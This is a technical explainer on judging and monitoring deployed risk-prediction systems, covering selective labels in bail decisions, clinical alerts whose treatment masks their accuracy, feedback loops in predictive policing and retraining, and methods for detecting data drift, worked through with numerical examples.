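Among released defendants, the flagged ones missed court more than twice as often as the others. But the two ranges in the last column overlap, so without further assumptions the court cannot be sure that flagged defendants are riskier. A database that stores zeros for detained defendants would show rates of 12% for the flagged group and 14.5% for the others, which would make flagged defendants appear less risky.

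*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on such data estimates risk for people a human has already selected, which may differ from the risk for everyone the model will score. For example, the judge may have noticed something absent from the file, such as relatives in the courtroom who promised to bring the defendant back. Released and detained defendants with identical scores would then differ in their real risk. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this as the hardest form of the problem and distinguishes it from poor proxies and from decisions that change an outcome but leave it observable.

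Selective labels also complicate monitoring. If judges release another 100 defendants next year and 40 of them miss court, the observed rate rises from 20% to 22.5% (180 of 800), although neither the tool nor the defendants have changed, so the court has to track the release rate as well as the outcome. Child-welfare agencies have the same problem. *Ground(less) Truth* notes that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are known only for reports that staff chose to investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the problem wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out.

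### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some judges release people whom others would detain, and those cases provide some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the court randomly assigned 500 of the 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The lenient judge released 450, of whom 105 missed court. The strict judge released 250, of whom 35 missed court.

The lenient judge's 500 defendants are a random half of the total, and only 50 of their outcomes are missing. If all 500 had been free, between 105 and 155 would have missed court, or 21% to 31%. Apart from chance variation, that range applies to all 1,000 defendants, and it is much narrower than 14% to 44%.

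A single figure requires a stronger assumption, such as that the rate rises in a straight line with the share of defendants released. The rate among released defendants was 14% for the judge who released half and 23.3% for the judge who released nine-tenths, so the line reaches 25.7% for a judge who releases everyone. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* uses real variation between judges in a similar way, to estimate outcomes under a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all defendants. The estimate depends on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random and on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge in the data. It also fails if the lenient judge affects attendance in another way, such as by ordering closer supervision.

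*Multi Margin Selection in Leniency Designs* raises the further objection that one judge may care most about the charge and another about the criminal record, so the two can release the same share of defendants but choose different people. Ranking judges from strict to lenient then doesn't describe how they decide. This undermines methods that assume a lenient judge would release everyone whom a strict judge releases. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* avoids that assumption. The range of 21% to 31% also avoids it, because it comes from one judge's caseload. A line through only two judges is less reliable, because their rates may differ for reasons other than leniency.

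Lakkaraju and colleagues also use the differences between judges, but to compare a model with human decisions. In their method, called contraction, an analyst starts with the 450 defendants the lenient judge released and removes the 200 with the highest scores. That leaves 250, as many as the strict judge released. If 30 of them missed court, compared with 35 of the strict judge's 250, selecting by score would have done better than the strict judge. Every outcome in the comparison is known because all these defendants were released. However, the method cannot test release rates above the lenient judge's 90%, and it evaluates a mixture of the lenient judge's decisions and the model's, because that judge had already chosen 50 people to detain.

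### Randomised audits

An organisation can also reverse a random sample of its decisions and observe what happens. If the court released 60 of the 300 detained defendants at random and 24 missed a hearing, the estimate for all 300 would be 120, and the overall rate would be 26%, or roughly 22% to 30% after allowing for sampling error. The calculation requires that the selection is random and that those selected are treated like other released defendants, but it requires no assumption about how judges think.

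The objection is ethical, because the court would be freeing people whom a judge considered too risky while keeping similar people in jail by lot. Audits are easier to defend where the reversed decision only adds a check, as when an agency investigates a few child-welfare reports it would normally have closed, or a hospital tests a few patients whom doctors would not have tested. Even these checks burden families and patients. Randomising whether judges see a risk assessment, as the Utah trial did, is less intrusive but does not show what detained defendants would have done if released.

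*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats the question of when to keep gathering outcomes as a trade-off between the losses incurred while learning and the benefit to later decisions. In the simplest version, where everyone looks alike to the decision-maker, the best policy applies a threshold that gets stricter as outcomes accumulate. This mathematical result does not settle whether a court may release people to gather outcomes.

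### Expert record review

If nobody can run an audit, experts can read the detained defendants' files and judge what would probably have happened. Three reviewers might conclude that 110 of the 300 detained defendants would have missed court, for an overall rate of 25%. Their estimate is an opinion that no later event will confirm. The court can test the reviewers on the files of released defendants with the outcomes removed, but reviewers who do well on those files may be less accurate about the riskier people whom judges detained.

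*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' past decisions in place of missing labels for types of case where the experts consistently made the same choice. Standard statistical corrections fail in these cases because they work by giving extra weight to the few observed cases of each type. If every judge detains a certain type of defendant, there are no observed cases to weight.

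Expert agreement can stand in for unobserved outcomes only if it reflects knowledge, because any prejudice the experts share becomes part of the label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested the idea in simulations modelled on child-maltreatment hotlines, where outcomes were available for training only for cases that staff had accepted. Combining expert agreement with observed outcomes gave the best results except when the experts shared a prejudice. An agency lacks the true outcomes available in a simulation, so it may be unable to tell whether its experts' agreement reflects knowledge or prejudice.

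### Reporting a range

The most cautious option is to publish the range and state what would narrow it. For example, the court could assume that detained defendants would have missed hearings exactly as often as released defendants with the same flag status, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". Then 40% of the 140 flagged detainees (56 people) and 18% of the 160 unflagged detainees (29 people) would have missed hearings, for an overall rate of 22.5%. The estimate also requires overlap, meaning that judges release at least some defendants of every type.

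Judges probably detain people for reasons outside the file, so 22.5% is likely to be too low. If the court assumes instead that detainees are between one and two times as risky as released defendants with the same flag, the range is 22.5% to 31%. The factor of two is a judgement, and anyone who disagrees can recalculate the range with another number.

Recent technical work has not removed the need for such assumptions. When the judge may have seen information that the algorithm lacked, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only ranges, and only for certain ways of counting errors. To get single estimates, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with giving common rules of thumb for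 selective labels a firmer basis and with demonstrating their methods on criminal-justice data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* discusses another approach, which assigns a cost to each missed hearing, new crime and detention. A court can total these costs for its current practice from its own records, but it needs the missing outcomes to compare that total with the costs of releasing more people.

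A wide range can still be enough for a decision. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, suggest asking whether the proposed action would be justified at every value in the range. A court that considers reminders worthwhile whenever more than 10% of defendants would miss a hearing can send them now, because the lowest possible rate is 14%. A court that would detain flagged defendants only if more than half of them would fail to appear can't tell from the range whether to detain them, because the rate for that group could be anything from 12% to 82%.

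## When acting on a recommendation changes the outcome

Unlike detaining a defendant, which hides an outcome, treating a patient can change one. If an alert brings a nurse to a patient in time to prevent deterioration, the record shows an alert followed by no deterioration, just as it would for a false alert. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) use the term "confounding medical intervention" for a treatment that is prompted by a prediction and alters the predicted outcome.

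### Why a successful alert looks inaccurate

The example alert from the first section flags 200 of 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on it, 60 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others would deteriorate. Suppose staff treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of those 60 deteriorations. The hospital then records 30 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 40 among the others.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
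|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value has halved, from 30% to 15% (30/200), and sensitivity has fallen from 60% to about 43% (30/70). The system also looks badly calibrated, because it gave the flagged patients an average risk of 30% and only 15% of them deteriorated. Yet its predictions are the same as before. If the treatment had worked for all 60 patients, positive predictive value and sensitivity would both be zero.

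Successful treatment can also lower a model's measured ranking accuracy. In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86 and altered the patient records to imitate successful treatment. They gave each untreated patient the model had flagged a set probability of being marked as treated. If a patient marked this way had suffered the bad outcome, they deleted that outcome with a second set probability. As both probabilities approached 1, the AUROC fell to 0.24, far worse than chance, although the model had not changed. A hospital that blamed the model for such a drop might retrain or abandon a system that was preventing harm.

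One measure does not change when staff act on the system's flags. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, is 760 / 800 = 95% in both tables because staff treated those patients as they always had. The hospital can therefore use it as a partial check on whether the system has got worse. If the system had got worse and flagged only 30 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate, the other 70 would be among the unflagged, up from 40, and successful treatment of flagged patients could not explain that rise.

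### Estimating what would have happened

To recover the true figures, the hospital has to estimate how many patients would have deteriorated without the system. Let D stand for a recorded deterioration, A for an alert, and CE for the system's causal effect, defined as the outcome rate with the system minus the rate without it. In the example, CE is 0.07 − 0.10 = −0.03.

In their derivation, Ansari and colleagues assume that the system affects patients only through its alerts. Under this assumption, unflagged patients have the same outcomes with or without the system, so its whole effect is on flagged patients.

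1. The outcome rate without the system is P(D) − CE = 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10.
2. Unflagged patients account for P(D and no A) = 0.04 of this, which leaves 0.06 for flagged patients.
3. Dividing by the share of patients flagged, P(A) = 0.20, gives 0.30.

Since P(D) minus P(D and no A) is P(D and A), these steps reduce to one formula:

True positive predictive value = P(D given A) − CE / P(A) = 0.15 + 0.03 / 0.20 = 30%.

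For sensitivity, the analyst works out what share of the deteriorations expected without the system were unflagged, and subtracts it from 1:

True sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no A) / (P(D) − CE) = 1 − 0.04 / 0.10 = 60%.

The arithmetic is easy once CE is known, but no hospital record contains it. The simplest estimate uses last year's deterioration rate, from before the alert went live, as the rate without the system. This assumes that nothing else has changed, which Ansari and colleagues consider untestable and often false. The estimate can also hide the decline in performance that the hospital is looking for. Suppose patients have become healthier, so that only 80 of 1,000 would now deteriorate without the alert. The alert flags 40 of those 80, and staff prevent 10 of the 40 deteriorations. The hospital records the same table as above, but the true positive predictive value is now 20% and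 the true sensitivity is 50%. An analyst who relies on last year's rate of 10% will still report 30% and 60%.

The preprint therefore calculates CE from the use and effect of treatment instead. For the periods before and after deployment, the analyst multiplies the share of patients treated by the average effect of treatment on them, then subtracts the earlier result from the later one. If staff treated 10% of patients before deployment and 22% after, and treatment lowered treated patients' risk by 25 percentage points in both periods, CE is (0.22 × −0.25) − (0.10 × −0.25) = −0.03.

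The 25-point treatment effect is usually estimated by comparing treated and untreated patients with similar records. Doctors often treat people who look ill in ways that are not recorded, so treated patients do worse than expected from their records, and the treatment seems less effective than it is. This is unmeasured confounding, and no test on the records can rule it out. If the analyst put the effect at 20 points, CE would be −0.024 and the corrected positive predictive value 27%, so a 5-point error in the treatment effect would cause a 3-point error in the result. The error would almost disappear if the system changed who received treatment without changing how many did, as in an intensive care unit that is always full, provided the confounding was the same before and after deployment.

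Ansari and colleagues tested the formulas on a million simulated patients in four scenarios. In the simplest, the hospital introduces a new treatment together with the alert. In the hardest, the alert and a new biomarker promote an existing treatment at the same time. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and observed positive predictive value about 65% below, but the corrected figures stayed close to the true values in every scenario. However, the conditions were favourable because the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see, so unmeasured confounding could not arise.

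The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or hospital stay, which excludes a frequently updated score like Stanford's. Its estimates can be wrong if staff respond to the absence of an alert. Suppose nurses in the example feel reassured about unflagged patients and check them less often, so 10 more of them deteriorate. CE is then −0.02. Even with this correct value, the formulas give a positive predictive value of 25% and a sensitivity of 50%, when the true figures are still 30% and 60%.

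### Withholding the output from some patients

A hospital can avoid these assumptions by hiding the output for a random sample of patients. The software still scores them, and their outcomes show what happens when nobody acts on the score.

It is easy to underestimate how many patients would be harmed by hiding alerts to measure sensitivity. If the example hospital hides the alert for 100 patients, about 10 will deteriorate, and the software will have flagged about 6 of them. Six out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 26% to 88%. To estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points either way, the hospital needs about 92 deteriorations, and so must hide alerts for about 920 patients. About 55 of those patients would deteriorate after a hidden alert. Since treatment prevents half of such deteriorations, staff could have prevented about 28 of them if they had seen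 the alerts.

On these grounds, Ansari and colleagues object to withholding alerts once clinicians rely on a system. The objection is weaker at the start, when nobody knows whether the alerts do more good than harm. Withholding alerts for some patients at that stage lets the hospital measure the system's accuracy among them and compare their outcomes with everyone else's.

Most trials of live systems try to answer the second question. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) favour cluster-randomised trials, which give the system to randomly chosen caregivers rather than randomly chosen patients. This design also helps because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to treat similar patients differently.

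*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a cluster-randomised trial of a live sepsis alert in a Thai hospital, with 256 sepsis patients in the alert group and 318 in the control group. The alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, and cut the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. The alert therefore changed what staff did, but four minutes is a small gain, and these figures don't measure whether patients fared better. Another randomised evaluation in the same review measured outcomes in 598 emergency patients. A sepsis flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist raised the median number of days alive and out of hospital, over 28 days, from 22.5 to 24.1. The evaluation tested the flag and the message together, so a hospital that installed only the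 flag could not assume it would see the same benefit.

### Tracking patients' outcomes without randomising

If withholding is unacceptable, the hospital can track deaths or emergencies directly instead of accuracy. This takes few resources and measures what the hospital cares about, but the results are harder to interpret. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians distrust the alerts or have no effective treatment to offer, and may improve because of the season or an unrelated change in practice.

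*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, a sepsis alert, that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The review presents this as evidence that the alert can save lives, but the study did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded. A short-staffed ward may answer alerts late and also give worse care in other ways, which may explain part of the difference in mortality.

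Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, recommend randomisation where feasible and list designs for when it is not. A hospital group can introduce the system at its sites on different dates and compare sites with and without it in the same month, which removes the effect of the season. It can project the earlier trend in outcomes forward and look for a departure. Or it can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as Gallo and colleagues did at Stanford. That comparison is convincing near the threshold but provides little evidence about patients with very high scores. Running the software without showing anyone its output gives accuracy figures for the hospital's own patients that are not distorted by responses to the alerts, but it cannot show whether the alerts would help those patients.

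### Monitoring that allows for treatment

Feng and colleagues have developed two ways to monitor accuracy while staff keep using the system. Both use cumulative-sum charts, which add up small deviations and raise an alarm when the total is large enough.

The method in their 2022 study uses only untreated patients, because treatment cannot have altered their outcomes. But doctors treat the patients at highest risk, so the untreated ones are a skewed sample and overall measures such as the AUROC are biased. The method therefore tracks the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk, and the study shows that this works under either of two conditions. The first is that, among patients with the same score and the same recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. The second is that doctors may pick out sicker patients to treat, but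 do so to the same extent throughout. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but only 24% of those left untreated do, because doctors spot and treat the worst cases. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 34% and the gap is still 6 points, the risk for all patients with that score has risen by 10 points, to 40%.

The gap may well change because clinicians' trust in a system changes. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians' use of the sepsis alert described above depended on their earlier experience with it. If staff trust a system so strongly that they treat nearly everyone with a high score, almost no untreated high-risk patients remain to monitor. In the simulations, over-reliance on the system substantially delayed detection when the change in risk was concentrated among high-risk patients, but made little difference when low-risk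 patients' risks changed just as much. On real surgical data, the method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for an unchanging model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare three targets for monitoring: average predictive values, predictive values within subgroups, and predicted risks that are too extreme for any subgroup. They simulated a system that predicts unplanned hospital readmission, with a clinician deciding whether to book a follow-up appointment. They tested each target both with clinicians deciding freely and with follow-up assigned partly at random. To correct for uneven treatment, the procedures for predictive values weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment received, so a patient who had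 a one-in-four chance of receiving that treatment counts as four.

A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was inconsistent. It raised an alarm fastest when risk rose in the whole population, because positive predictive value had already dropped when the system went live, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Of the three approaches that allowed for treatment, checking for predicted risks that were too extreme was consistently the best, and it worked about as well without randomisation. However, a ward manager would not recognise the resulting statistic, and it reacts to miscalibration in even a small subgroup.

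Randomising treatment sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received the option clinicians seldom chose. When the change affected the common option, randomisation slowed detection because it moved patients out of the affected group. A hospital that plans to randomise treatment for monitoring should therefore simulate the likely changes first.

These procedures test whether performance has changed but, unlike the correction by Ansari and colleagues, don't estimate by how much. They are suited to raising an alarm, while the correction gives the figures a hospital needs to choose a new threshold. Without randomisation, both depend on the records containing whatever influenced the doctors.

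### Predictions that make themselves come true

An alert that leads to more care tends to look worse than it is, while a prediction of a bad outcome that leads to less care tends to look better. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that probably would not help them.

Their main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer, then decides to reserve it for the patients a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new rule takes treatment away from the people who benefit from it.

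Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If all of them receive radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survive six months. Without radiotherapy, 70 and 20 survive. Under the new rule, 20 more patients die within six months, but a monitor would see the model's AUROC rise from 0.65 to 0.75. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours widens the difference in survival between the two groups.

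A change in AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was treated before and whether the system directs treatment towards patients with good or bad predicted outcomes. If a hospital treated nobody and then begins to treat high-risk patients, a fall in AUROC indicates benefit and a rise indicates harm. If it treated everybody and then stops treating patients with a poor outlook, a rise indicates harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these rules for a simple case with one yes-or-no input and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their patient mix also changes, so the rules can guide interpretation but cannot replace a trial.

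The same study also proves that if a model was well calibrated on historical data and remains so after deployment, acting on it has made no difference to outcomes. In the ward example, flagged patients had a 30% risk of deteriorating without action. If 30% of them still deteriorate once staff are responding to alerts, the responses are not preventing deterioration, unless some other change has cancelled out the benefit. A hospital that treats steady calibration as proof of success may therefore keep a useless alert.

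### The policing loop

In the cancer example, the prediction changes what happens to people, but predictive policing can confirm its own forecasts without any change in crime, because police record crime where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which area an officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

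Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other. A sensible allocation would be close to even. But in the urn, each crime found in the second area makes the next visit there more likely, and only visited areas produce records. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of visits to the second area approaches 100%. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so old records can cause a lasting difference in visits between areas with the same rate.

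They repeated the exercise with data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. When they compared the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn model sent every patrol there. Residents' crime reports do not depend on patrols, so adding them reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often the system sends officers to that area. If patrols spend 90 days in one area and 10 in another, and find a crime on one day in ten in both, they record nine crimes in the first area and one in the second. Keeping each record from the first area with a probability of 10% and each from the second with a probability of 90% leaves an average of 0.9 in both, which correctly shows equal crime. When they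 filtered the input to PredPol, a commercial policing system, this way, its simulated allocations fluctuated around the right proportions instead of varying wildly between runs.

The filter corrects for where officers go but not for what they notice or choose to record there, because the analysis assumes that both discoveries and residents' reports follow the true crime rate. The large differences in arrest rates between Memphis and Nashville suggest that this assumption is unsafe, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail without it.

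### Retraining on outcomes the system has changed

The policing loop occurs through retraining, and the same can happen in a hospital. Suppose the example ward refits its model to each year's records and flags anyone with a predicted risk above 20%. The first model predicts a 30% risk for one type of patient. Staff treat these patients and 15% of them deteriorate, so the next model predicts a 15% risk for the same type of patient. That is below the threshold, so staff do not treat them and 30% deteriorate. The third model then predicts a 30% risk again, and the ward would end up treating these patients every other year.

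*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of such loops. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, F(θ) for the data that arise when people act on that model, and L(θ′, F(θ)) for the average error on those data of a model with parameters θ′.

- A model θ is performatively stable if no other θ′ has a lower error L(θ′, F(θ)). Retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.
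- A model θ is performatively optimal if it minimises L(θ, F(θ)), the error of each model on the data that this same model produces.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards enough to have one clear minimum) and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The ward violates the last condition, because moving a prediction from 21% to 19% switches treatment off. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a variant that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between models. Slower retraining could not help on the ward, because no prediction for these patients is stable.

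Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable model can be far from optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the error measure is strongly convex and neither the error nor the data respond too sharply to changes in the model.

"Optimal" here means only the lowest prediction error, which is a poor guide to what is good for people. An example in *Performative Prediction* shows this when numbers are added. Suppose one group has a 70% risk of a bad outcome, and a score above 50% adds a tenth of the excess to that risk. A second group has a 30% risk, and scores below 50% reduce it in the same way. For the first group, the stable score is about 72%, which matches the resulting outcome rate. The optimal score is 75%, although the outcome rate is then only 72.5%. This exaggerated score has a lower average error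 because it pushes people towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

Even a stable and accurate score can mislead its reader. If the ward lowered its threshold to 10%, staff would go on treating these patients and the model's prediction would settle at 15%, their true risk with treatment. A nurse who took 15% for the risk without treatment might decide that the patient could wait. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the outcome under each treatment option. Such a model would show the nurse both risks, 30% without treatment and 15% with it, but producing them requires the same comparison of treated and untreated patients that makes CE so hard to estimate.

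## Detecting changes in the inputs before outcomes are known

Outcomes can take months to arrive, and treatment may have changed them by then. A system's inputs and scores are available as soon as it runs, so the deploying organisation can check them for drift every day. These checks can show that the data have changed, but such changes do not always make the system less accurate.

### Comparing two periods

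In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) monitored a model designed to detect nine findings on chest X-rays. They used 90,581 studies taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021.

1. Fix a reference period in which the system's accuracy is known. Theirs was October to December 2019.
2. Choose a window of recent cases. Theirs covered 30 days and moved forward one day at a time.
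3. Calculate how far the window differs from the reference period. They combined differences in the images' appearance, the data stored with them and the model's outputs into one drift score.
4. Set a threshold in advance. Theirs was a drift score of 10.
5. When the score crosses the threshold, find out what changed and whether accuracy has suffered.

A longer window makes the drift score steadier but delays the alarm. Massachusetts declared a COVID-19 state of emergency on 10 March 2020, and the score crossed 10 about 27 days later, because the first windows after that date still contained many earlier X-rays. The reference period also matters, because a hospital that compares January with the previous autumn will detect winter illness every year. The same months of the previous year may be a better choice.

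### Missing values, units and codes

The simplest checks need little statistics. Each week, an analyst can, for each input, count the missing values, look at the range and list any codes that have not appeared before.

A range check, which flags values outside plausible limits, catches a change of units on the first day. For example, if a laboratory starts to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a normal result of 1.0 becomes 88. Software that still expects the old unit will treat a healthy patient as gravely ill. The check also catches a single implausible value, which Guan and colleagues class as an anomaly rather than drift. Such a value can cause a confident wrong prediction without changing the overall distribution.

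The analyst has to count missing values before the software fills them in. Many systems carry a patient's last result forward, so if a laboratory feed fails, the inputs can look normal for days. Missing and late inputs also tracked the loss of calibration most closely in Kopanitsa's four systems.

Changed codes are harder to repair. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, studied the records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019. In that period the hospital switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, which raised the number of available codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The researchers trained a model on each year's records to predict death in hospital and tested it on every year. Both the data and the models' performance separated the years into two groups,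 before and after the switch, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters to soften its effect. The evidence is an association across only twelve years, and the anonymised dates could be wrong by a year, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

### Testing one input at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of a numerical input, such as age, between two periods. For every age, the analyst finds the share of patients at or below it in each period, and the test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of patients were 65 or younger in the reference period, 40% are now, and no other age has a wider gap, the statistic is 0.10. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap must reach about 0.136 with 200 patients in each period, but only about 0.019 with 10,000 in each.

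A significance test can miss a large change in a small hospital and raise an alarm over a trivial one in a big hospital. When Merkow and colleagues monitored X-rays with two methods based on significance tests, both regularly raised alarms when nothing substantial had changed. Testing many inputs or testing every day leads to more false alarms. With 50 stable inputs, a 5% significance level produces two or three false alarms per round on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here, but it makes real changes harder to detect. Separate tests also miss changes in combinations of inputs. For example, if high blood pressure became rarer among old patients and more common among young ones, the overall distributions of age and blood pressure might not change.

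The population stability index measures the size of a change instead of its significance. The analyst sorts an input or a score into bins and adds up the following quantity over all of them:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Score bin | Reference period | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
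| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Analysts commonly treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a major change. These cut-offs are conventions with no fixed relation to accuracy or workload. If the high bin contains the patients the example hospital flags, alerts have risen from 200 to 300 per 1,000 patients, yet the index of 0.063 counts as stable.

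The index also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Merging the low and middle bins would reduce it to 0.054, and an empty bin makes it impossible to calculate. Small samples inflate the index. With ten bins and 100 patients in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, which counts as a moderate change under the convention.

### Testing whole records

Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the inputs together, so it can detect changes in combinations. The analyst chooses a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as records differ more, and then averages it over pairs of records:

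MMD² = average similarity within the old records + average similarity within the new records − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the average similarity between records is 0.6 within each period and 0.5 between the two periods, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If nothing has changed, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. To test whether 0.2 could be due to chance, the analyst shuffles the records between the two periods many times and counts how often the result is at least 0.2. The method becomes less sensitive as the number of inputs grows, and its running time rises with the square of the number of records. It also does not identify which input changed.

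Another option is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones and test it on records held back from training. If the data have not changed, it should be right about half the time. The classifier also picks out the records most typical of the new period, which a doctor can read. It needs a fair number of records, and it can tell the two periods apart for a harmless reason, such as a new version number on a form.

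The analyst can also apply any of these tests to the system's scores. This avoids alarms about inputs that barely affect the score, but it misses input changes whose effects on the score cancel out.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*, using two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They simulated changes by, for example, adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing examples of one digit. The table gives the share of these changes that each method detected, by the number of new images available.

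| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Tests on the scores did best at every sample size, and they are convenient because a hospital already has the scores. But changes that affected only some images were hard to detect. With 1,000 images, score tests detected 84% of the changes that affected every image and 54% of those that affected a tenth of the images.

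Some of the detected changes did no harm. In one test, the old photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones showed them from the other. The methods detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate on the new photographs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking for harm by having an expert label only the records that the classifier most confidently identifies as new. In their experiments, this meant labeling between one in 100 and one in 1,000 records. This check may exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy because it measures accuracy on the most unusual cases. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), researchers had yet to test the approach on medical images.

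### Estimating accuracy from the system's own confidence

If a system is well calibrated, its predicted risks can also be used to estimate its accuracy. In the example hospital, they add up to 60 expected deteriorations among the 200 flagged patients and 40 among the others, so the hospital can estimate a positive predictive value of 30% and a sensitivity of 60% on the day it scores the patients. Suppose sicker patients arrive, and the system flags 300 with an average risk of 32% and does not flag 700 with an average risk of 6%. The expected deteriorations are then 96 and 42, and the estimated sensitivity is 96 / 138, or about 70%.

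These estimates assume that P(Y given X), the risk for patients with given inputs, has not changed. Suppose the ward adopts a drug that halves every patient's risk, and the drug is not among the system's inputs. The scores stay the same, so the estimated positive predictive value is still 30%, but only 30 of the 200 flagged patients would now deteriorate, so the true value is 15%. No test on inputs or scores could detect the error, because neither has changed. This method would not have detected the change at the VA either, because the average predicted risk there stayed the same while the outcome became rarer.

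Even when the scores do change, they may not reveal why. In the outbreak example from the first section, the number of patients who would deteriorate doubled to 200 and the system flagged about 244 patients instead of 200. An analyst who assumes that the stated risks are still right will expect about 30% of the 244, or 73 patients, to deteriorate. An analyst who assumes label shift will keep the old sensitivity (60%) and false-positive rate (15.6%) and work out the new outcome frequency from the share of patients flagged:

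(24.4% − 15.6%) / (60% − 15.6%) = about 20%

That implies 200 deteriorations, 120 of them among flagged patients. The same number of alerts could therefore include an estimated 73 or 120 true alerts, and the hospital needs outcomes to choose between these estimates.

A hospital can also compare the system's outputs with those of other models. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a monitor that runs five independent models alongside a commercial detector of brain bleeds and treats disagreement as a sign of low confidence. The monitor doesn't need access to the product's internals, which vendors rarely provide. But if a new scanner causes all six models to make the same error, there will be no disagreement to detect. Stanford HAI therefore treats uncertainty as only one part of oversight, alongside problems such as poor image quality.

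### Drift and accuracy in hospital records

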